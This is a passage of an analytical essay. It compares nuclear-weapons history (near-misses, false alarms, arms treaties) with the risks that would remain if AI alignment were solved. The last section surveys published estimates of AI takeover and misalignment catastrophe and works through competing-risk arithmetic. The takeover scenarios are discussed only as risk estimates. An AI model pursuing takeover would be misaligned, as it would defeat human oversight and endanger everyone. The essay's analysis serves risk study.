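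According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans dispute parts of this story. In one account, the critical moment came just after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. None of the accounts involves a fault in the torpedo, which would probably have worked as designed if the captain had fired it.

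The crisis ended with a bargain. That evening the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would quietly remove its missiles from Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Even those directly involved disagreed about how close they had come to disaster. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in 100.

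### Kashmir and Ukraine

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year Pakistani soldiers had secretly occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The planners apparently assumed that nuclear weapons would discourage India from hitting back hard, a case of risk compensation that led to a war.

India fought to retake the posts but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. The danger grew when Pakistan's foreign secretary hinted that his country might use any weapon it had. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles, possibly without the prime minister's knowledge. Pakistani officials denied it. The fighting ended in July 1999, after India recaptured important heights and Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw.

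In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India bombed what it called terrorist sites across the border, and several days of air battles and missile and drone attacks followed.

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. A Pakistani commander might have mistaken the strikes for an attempt to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Both sides took steps to avoid escalation, and their military operations chiefs agreed a ceasefire by telephone on 10 May 2025. The two countries fought further into each other's territory than in 1999 without using nuclear weapons, but they may go further still next time.

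When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and he soon put his nuclear forces on special alert. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) describes a report's finding that he has since repeatedly used nuclear signals to deter Western involvement, and that he moved shorter-range nuclear weapons to Belarus. Western countries kept their troops out of the fighting but sent Ukraine increasingly powerful weapons.

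The worst moment so far was probably in autumn 2022, when Russian forces were retreating and American officials feared that Putin might use a small nuclear weapon to prevent a collapse. The immediate danger eased after Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson in fairly good order. Washington had also warned Moscow privately, and China had spoken out against nuclear threats. But the war continues, and SIPRI reports that Russia has fired Oreshnik missiles at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. They carried ordinary warheads but can also carry nuclear ones, and an observer cannot tell which kind a missile in flight is carrying.

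### Warnings of attacks that nobody had launched

False alarms make it harder to separate technical safety from political danger, because they involve faults both in equipment and in how people pass on information.

| Date | What operators thought they saw | What had really happened | Why nobody fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
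| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought five missiles too few for a real attack |
| 25 January 1995 | A missile near Norway, possibly from an American submarine | Scientists had launched a research rocket, and Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crews | Its course led away from Russia |

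False alarms were more dangerous during political crises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. In calm times, an officer might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million. After an alarm, the officer should put the chance that it is real at only about 0.1%. In a crisis, the officer might put the daily chance of an attack at 1%, and should then consider the same alarm about 91% likely to be real.

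The false alarm of September 1983 came when the Soviet Union was much closer to a crisis than in most years. Its air force had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to place missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Relations between Moscow and Washington were unusually good during the 1995 alarm, but President Yeltsin still activated the briefcase from which he could have ordered a launch. The alarm passed within minutes. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but officers would be more likely to believe those that remained.

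Governments can give themselves more time to check whether a warning of attack is real by keeping fewer warheads ready to launch. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), about 2,100 warheads are ready for use at short notice. Leaders choose to keep them ready because they fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack.

### Why good hardware may not be enough

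The political scientist Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* makes the best-known argument that organisations will fail even with good equipment. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for anyone to step in. Other scholars had studied organisations such as aircraft carrier crews and concluded that training, backups and a strong safety culture could make dangerous work very reliable.

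Sagan tested the two views against declassified American records. In one of his examples, from the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, raised the alarm after shooting at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The wrong bell rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots rushed to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons because they thought war had started. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

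Sagan also showed that a backup can create new dangers. In 1968 the Air Force kept a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs flying near its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it. The bomber that caught fire and crashed near the base was on this mission. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both the radar and the crew who could have explained why, as they might have in a real attack. Sagan adds that organisations learn poorly from mistakes like these, because officials protect their reputations by hiding them or blaming junior staff.

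Critics can answer that nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident and that people caught every one of these errors in time. That record is good evidence that the safeguards are worth having, but weaker evidence that they will always hold, since the outcome sometimes depended on one person's judgement. Sagan's argument therefore weakens the claim that engineers mastered safe handling. They mastered the warhead, but a warhead that can survive a fire does not protect against a pilot who mistakenly believes he has orders to use it.

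### Deep cuts, then no limits

Political decisions have also made the world safer. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the number of warheads fell 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after leaders in Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties and the Cold War ended, and no engineering breakthrough caused it. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and South Africa dismantled the few bombs it had built.

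Smaller arsenals limit how much harm a war could do, but they don't necessarily make war less likely. The United States and Russia could each still devastate the other after suffering a surprise attack, so the cuts have not ended their mutual vulnerability. The total warhead count is also misleading because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 at the start of 2026.

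New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia shrug as landmark nuclear treaty expires* (2026) reports that Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never officially followed up. His administration wanted talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

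Russia then said that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. No inspector can confirm that either country is doing so. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator for New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could quickly add them to its own missiles.

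Hours after the treaty expired, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the Kremlin's spokesman described an understanding that both would act responsibly and start negotiating soon.

Six months later they had made little progress. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in new proposals. By late September the Kremlin was calling talks "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

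On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads, while Russia has about 4,400 available for use and the United States about 3,700.

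*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that in 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the same words about nuclear war. Deep cuts in nuclear weapons followed, but only because the two leaders then negotiated treaties and let inspectors check compliance.

### What a lasting risk looks like in numbers

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show how large the yearly risk is. If the risk had been a steady 1% a year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%. Forecasts are therefore the main way to estimate the risk.

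*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough survey of expert forecasts. The survey asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The table gives each group's median answer, and the other two columns show what that answer would mean if the yearly risk stayed constant.

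| Group | Chance by 2045 | Yearly risk | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 0.24% | 22% |
| American public | 10% | 0.5% | 39% |

A one-in-400 chance of disaster each year would add up to more than a one-in-five chance over a century, though the annual risk is easy to ignore.

The median expert in the survey thought that an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 was about as likely as a deliberate attack, at roughly 1% each. The estimate for accidents is much higher than American warhead safety standards would suggest, perhaps because the question covered every nuclear-armed country.

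But these experts expected very different consequences from each kind of event. The median expert would quadruple the forecast for 2045 if they knew that a deliberate nuclear attack was coming, triple it for an attack by a country that wrongly believed it was under attack, and leave it unchanged for an accidental explosion. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accident, because the shock might push governments to act.

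These numbers are very rough. Half of the experts gave answers between 1% and 18.5%, and few of them came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In a 2022 survey, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is higher than the 1% that superforecasters later gave for the far lower threshold of 10 million deaths by 2045. The surveys had different participants and dates, and the first covered five more years, but a larger disaster can't be more likely than a smaller one over the same period. The 2024 survey also came before New START expired and before India and Pakistan fought in 2025.

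Participants thought that people already knew how to reduce the danger. The median expert expected the risk to fall by a quarter if a secure communications network linked the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, by a fifth if each state reviewed how its weapons might go off by mistake, and by half if six such measures were adopted together. But the same experts gave the network and the reviews only a 15% chance each of being adopted, rising to only 25% and 30% if someone spent $500 million promoting them.

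## Where aligned AI differs from nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons is a useful guide to aligned AI only if the two technologies share the features that kept nuclear weapons dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and identifies four areas in which people make the comparison.

Some writers who compare AI with nuclear technology study the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists first tried to control what they had discovered. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and concludes that a leading AI developer shouldn't expect secrecy to keep rivals far behind. Others look at strategy between great powers, or at international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The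 newest group studies national safety rules, mostly those for nuclear power stations.

Critics say AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that it can be useful even where the two differ. It supplies a vocabulary for talking about deterrence, shows which ideas would fail for AI and why, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered equally bold ones. She defends the comparison as an aid to thinking, but this doesn't show that the risk from aligned AI would behave like nuclear risk. Her sample also leans towards people who find the comparison useful, since she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

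### Whether a lead could defeat retaliation

Nuclear powers deter one another because each could destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack. Once a country can do this, it gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau of this kind, so rivals would have no natural point at which to stop developing it.

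Some worry that a country far enough ahead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AI will break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers out of total war. James Fearon argues that it will not, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), because the leading country would need either a strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

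Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country hides 200 missile launchers, and that an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even in the middle row, the attacker has a nearly one-in-five chance of losing a city. Fearon adds that the attacker couldn't know which row applied, because nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and asked whether the president would believe it.

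The defender would also respond, perhaps by building decoys, moving launchers at random, keeping submarines in large lakes, or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to be one reason it developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

The table assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once. Fearon answers that countries can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. The launchers would also recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy them physically. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks sensible policy is impossible if people can assume AI has any power they like.

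I see no flaw in this argument for a lead of a few years. It is less convincing for a lead of decades, because an economy many times larger than its rival's could build sensors and interceptors on a scale nobody has planned for.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, warns that a government might attack because it believed a rival would soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if no such strike was possible.

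If Fearon is right, and leaders believe him, this difference matters little. A nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade, so it would have less reason to cut corners or strike first. If leaders doubt him, AI rivalry is harder to manage than nuclear rivalry has been. His argument applies only to the handful of countries that have nuclear weapons, and it implies that solving alignment would not remove the danger of nuclear war.

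### A plan that failed and a treaty that held

Whether rivals can destroy one another may also affect what they can agree on. In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had about seven. A State Department committee proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote much of the plan. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would have a large head start if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its plants and material in stages.

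President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had already made the plan tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would also have to open its uranium resources to a survey before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

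Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American and Soviet governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December the Baruch Plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

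Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed secrets that the Soviet Union thought it needed to survive, and any order of steps for carrying out the plan would have favoured one side.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara had thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and Australia. The United States and the Soviet Union quietly worked together to prevent this. Under the treaty, five nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament, while other members gave up the right to build any and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

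Hatz recounts a RAND study in which Boudreaux and co-authors (2025) attribute the contrast to mutual vulnerability. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. The later treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and co-authors therefore doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

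The timing fits their explanation, and Fujimoto and Benz likewise place the main era of arms control after the United States had lost most of its early advantage. But the 1968 treaty was also an easier bargain for rivals to strike at any time, because it let them keep the bomb and restrained everyone else, whereas Baruch wanted them to give it up. These two cases alone can't show how much of the difference in outcome came from vulnerability.

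By this argument, if a lead in AI could be decisive, the winner might never become vulnerable enough to want a treaty. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction hope that the threat of sabotage would create that vulnerability. If no lead is decisive, rivals might start with something like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fearon thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping AI-made weapons from terrorists, even if they won't limit each other. But the 1968 treaty came 19 years after the first Soviet test, and AI may not allow that much time. Such bargains also need upkeep. A 2025 report from CGSR, a security research centre at an American weapons laboratory, describes rising concern that the treaty's bargain is close to collapse.

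### A technology in daily use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while people use AI every day and companies earn money from it. Limits on AI would therefore take away benefits that voters and businesses already have.

Oppenheimer's group faced a smaller version of this problem, because uranium can fuel power stations as well as bombs. They hoped to "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that it would run a reactor but not explode. The method didn't work well enough to rely on. Separating the safe uses of AI from the dangerous ones looks harder, since a model that can repair software can use the same skill to break into it.

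Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into an arms control "dead zone" because inspectors would have to see a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts. These markers would help only if unmarked civilian models couldn't do the same military work, and general-purpose models often could.

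A moral taboo would also be harder to establish for AI. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* recommends global rules that stigmatise dangerous AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped stigmatise nuclear weapons. But by then the world had seen Hiroshima, and everyone would know if a government used a nuclear weapon again. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may do no visible harm before governments try to control them. Solving alignment could make a taboo even harder to establish, because AI systems would stop going rogue in the small, alarming ways that now attract attention.

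AI's economic value does make bargaining easier. Countries that signed the 1968 treaty gained access to nuclear technology whose economic value was often modest, while countries that accepted limits on AI could gain a share of much greater wealth. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI among countries that regulate it and restrict supplies to those that don't.

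### Uranium, software and chips

Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh the most important ingredient of a bomb, material that is scarce, hard to make and radioactive. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and nobody can recall it once it is public. Advanced chips are easier to track than models but harder to track than bomb material. Few companies can make them, and large data centres are hard to hide, but chips give off no radiation.

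Even so, people in the industry have often favoured a nuclear model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the IAEA as an example, and that Sam Altman has also called for an agency on its scale. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that this model might suit AI only if it poses serious risks, needs substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. He thinks AI that is dangerous but easily accessible is more like genetic engineering.

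A dangerous AI system that only states and large companies can afford to build may later come within reach of small groups. If a model cost $1 billion to build this year and the cost fell tenfold each year, it would cost $1 million after three years, which a criminal gang could afford. Controls on chips would then delay such groups by a few years, whereas bomb material has stayed out of their reach for eight decades. Falling costs therefore make misuse harder to prevent than nuclear terrorism. They matter less for rivalry between great powers, because the strongest systems would still need enormous data centres that a rival could see.

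### Companies that build the AI

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies now lead AI. No company has ever had its own nuclear arsenal, but an AI company always has its newest model before its government does. AI companies also have customers abroad and investors to satisfy, so a treaty between governments would work only if companies obeyed it.

Companies also make the problem easier in one way, because Washington and Beijing can each order their own companies to adopt a safe method, while there is no world government to order Washington or Beijing to do so. Hatz finds the research on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, because it suggests that regulators can adapt rules already proven in other industries. Some of it recommends a principle from nuclear power, under which the operator must show in advance that certain risks will stay below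 a fixed limit. If a reliable alignment method existed, regulators could require it in the same way. The danger that companies would skip a safe method is therefore more like the problem of reactor safety than the arms race, unless a government is itself in a hurry.

### What bombs never replaced

A ruler can't use a hydrogen bomb to collect taxes or arrest a judge. North Korea's weapons protect the Kim family from invasion by far larger countries, but the family still needs soldiers, police and officials who obey. AI soldiers and officials could remove that need.

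Nuclear history offers almost no help in preventing governments from using AI against their own citizens. Governments signed arms treaties because each feared the other's weapons, and they have much less reason to bargain over whether a rival replaces its police with AI. Citizens can't retaliate as nuclear powers can, and their closest equivalent, refusing to work, would matter less as AI replaced them. Fearon touches on this problem when he says that racing for an AI of almost unlimited power would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

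### Better defences and better inspectors

Nobody has found a reliable defence against nuclear attack, whereas AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Fearon guesses that in ordinary warfare it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Generals might also be less willing to launch complicated attacks if they feared that an enemy had hacked their systems. Better defence can still alarm a rival, as Russia's response to missile shields showed.

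A dispute over Soviet secrets helped defeat the Baruch Plan. AI inspectors that reported only violations might also have eased that dispute, if both sides had trusted them. Sarah Kreps argues that advanced AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, so the greatest danger lies in the uncertain years before it arrives. A faster, more open race might therefore be safer, in her view. Miles Brundage replies that haste makes developers careless. Solving alignment would strengthen Kreps's case somewhat, since careful developers would have a method for aligning their systems. It wouldn't address Brundage's further concern that AI will make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier.

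### Safety that has to be renewed

A warhead with a modern safety design can stay safe for decades with maintenance, but an AI company replaces its best model every few months and has to align each new one. Even with a reliable method, not every developer will do this properly every time.

Suppose there is a 2% chance in each generation that some leading developer applies the alignment method so badly that a dangerous system results. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such failure is 33%. At 0.2% per generation, it is about 4%. Older aligned systems could help check newer ones, which might keep the chance per generation low.

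Agreements would also go out of date. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons changed over decades, while AI may advance considerably during a single negotiation. If inspectors took a year to agree on a test, developers could already have replaced the model it was meant for.

### Which parts look nuclear

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Aligned AI | Effect on the political problem |
|---|---|---|---|
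| Rivals fear a technology that works as intended | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| A leader's promise not to exploit an advantage is hard to believe | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| The loser of the race can still retaliate | Yes, between nuclear powers | Probably, but less surely after a long lead | Harder if leaders doubt it |
| Everyday use | Almost none for the weapons | Constant and profitable | Limits harder, bargains easier |
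| What inspectors can track | Scarce, radioactive material | Chips and data centres, but not copies of software | Harder, especially for misuse |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly companies | Easier within a country, harder between countries |
| Need for soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Remains | Could disappear | Much harder |
| Help with defence and inspection | Little | Possibly a great deal | Easier |
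| Keeping it safe | Maintenance | New work for each generation | Harder |

Of the risks that would remain if alignment were solved, rivalry between states most resembles nuclear danger. Engineers can't remove it, because each government fears what the other's technology will do when it works as intended. Inspections and treaties could reduce it, as could leaders' belief that their countries could survive losing the race. Nuclear danger has lasted 80 years because neither side could win, but if one side might win the AI race, much of the danger could fall within a few years.

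Terrorists who misused aligned AI would have the same aim as nuclear terrorists, but the capability would spread more like knowledge of genetic engineering. Keeping materials scarce would therefore help less, and defences would matter more.

Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI's effects on power within a state. Even in a country with no foreign enemies, people who control obedient AI could stage a coup, or people whose work is no longer needed could slowly lose influence. Deterrence and arms treaties wouldn't prevent either, so the safeguards would have to come from domestic law.

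## Estimates of how much risk would remain

Many people have published a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called p(doom), but only a few have said how much of it comes from misalignment and how much from other dangers. These breakdowns are the closest thing to published estimates of residual risk, but they cover different outcomes and periods, and they are mostly guesses.

### Inside Christiano's 46%

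In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He split the total as follows:

| What goes wrong | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| People spoil the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

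AI takeover makes up less than half of Christiano's total. He divided its 22% into a 15% chance that AI systems built by people would take over and a 7% chance that those systems would behave but would build smarter ones that took over later. A reliable alignment method should remove most of the 15%. It would remove the 7% only if the AI systems building the smarter ones used the method as carefully as people had.

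Christiano warned that these numbers had about half a significant figure and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only the 15% had much to do with his job. The numbers are more than three years old, so they are better evidence of how he divided the problem than of what he would say now.

### Half the blame

An older survey suggests that other researchers divided the danger similarly. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent questions to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), the respondents estimated the probability of each of several causes.

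The median respondent put 50% on the three scenarios that involved misaligned AI, combined. The rest went to wars that would not have happened without AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios", most of which nobody had described publicly. Respondents disagreed a lot, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

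These percentages are shares of the blame for a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely one is. Two people could both have answered 50% even if one put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 40%.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the following five years. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the risks they knew about, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

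| Danger, late 2025 to late 2030 | Existing practices continue | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

These experts see misalignment as one of several dangers of similar size, and weapons and concentrated power look harder to reduce. But "catastrophic" here could mean a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, which is far short of a large share of humanity. The ranking may therefore be a poor guide to the worst outcomes, where an AI takeover might well matter more.

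In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail humanity's potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war along the way. Since 30% of the remaining 80% is 24%, his total is 44%.

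Alexander's 44% does not confirm Christiano's 46%, because neither man measured anything and their estimates cover different things. Alexander thinks that even after a successful coup things would probably go fine, because a secure dictator in a very rich world would have no reason to be brutal except sadism. His 30% should be higher if a lasting loss of most people's say counts as a catastrophe. The 23% that nonplus gave for extreme concentration of power covers only one of the dangers on Alexander's list.

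In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median estimate was 10%. About 88% of their answers named rogue AI as the most likely primary cause, 10% named competitive pressure, and almost none named misuse.

These answers don't show that solving alignment would remove nearly all the danger, because each model had to pick a single cause. A model that attributed 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 20% to each of the three other options would still have picked rogue AI. Kauk also thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, shaped by the developers' training, so they are weak evidence about the risk itself.

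### Numbers that answer different questions

People often compare these figures as if they measured the same thing. Grey and Segerie list Christiano's 46% alongside other people's estimates of extinction, although he put the chance of most people dying at 20%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly lists Dario Amodei's 10–25% under extinction from losing control of superintelligence, while noting that his figure also covers intentional misuse. Solving alignment would remove a different share of the risk in each estimate.

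The estimates also cover different periods. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* put the risk at about 5% by 2070, counting only misaligned AI that seeks power. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Who is asked and how the question is worded matter as much. When researchers asked 1,321 AI specialists in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the gap is probably due to the audience having chosen to attend, the change in wording, and AI progress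 between the two surveys.

Adding up the risks within one survey doesn't give a reliable total either. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5% even with precautions, so the sum would be more than 120%. The categories overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The risks also share causes, and one disaster often makes another more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, for example, that a catastrophe may speed up a loss of human control.

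### The arithmetic of competing risks

Even a clean breakdown of risk by cause understates the risk that would remain if alignment were solved, because terrorists can't ruin a future that misaligned AI has already ruined. Statisticians call risks like these, where one event prevents another, competing risks. Curing heart disease, for example, would raise the number of cancer deaths, because some patients who would have died of a heart attack at 60 would instead die of cancer at 70.

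As an example with invented numbers, say misalignment causes disaster in 20 of 100 futures. If other dangers ruin 15% of the remaining 80, that adds 12, so 32 end badly. If alignment were solved, the other dangers would apply to all 100 futures and ruin 15, so the number that end badly would fall by 17 rather than 20.

In general, if m is the chance of disaster from misalignment and r is the chance of disaster from everything else in a future that escapes misalignment, the total is

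m + (1 − m) × r.

If solving alignment changed nothing else, the remaining risk would be the chance of catastrophe in futures where misalignment does not cause one. Published breakdowns usually give the risk from other dangers as a share of all futures, which is a smaller number, so it has to be divided by the probability that misalignment does not cause a catastrophe. Christiano puts the other dangers at 24% and AI takeover at 22%, so the remaining risk would be 24 / 78, or about 31%. If a method prevented only takeovers by AI that people build, which he puts at 15%, the figure would be 31 / 85, or about 36%. Alexander already gives his estimate as 30% of the remaining futures, though a reliable alignment method would remove the part of it that comes from partial misalignment.

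This calculation assumes that solving alignment does not change r, which is doubtful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment can make misuse more practical, which would raise r. If r rose from 15% to 20%, solving alignment would still make the world much safer. r would have to reach 32% to cancel the gain.

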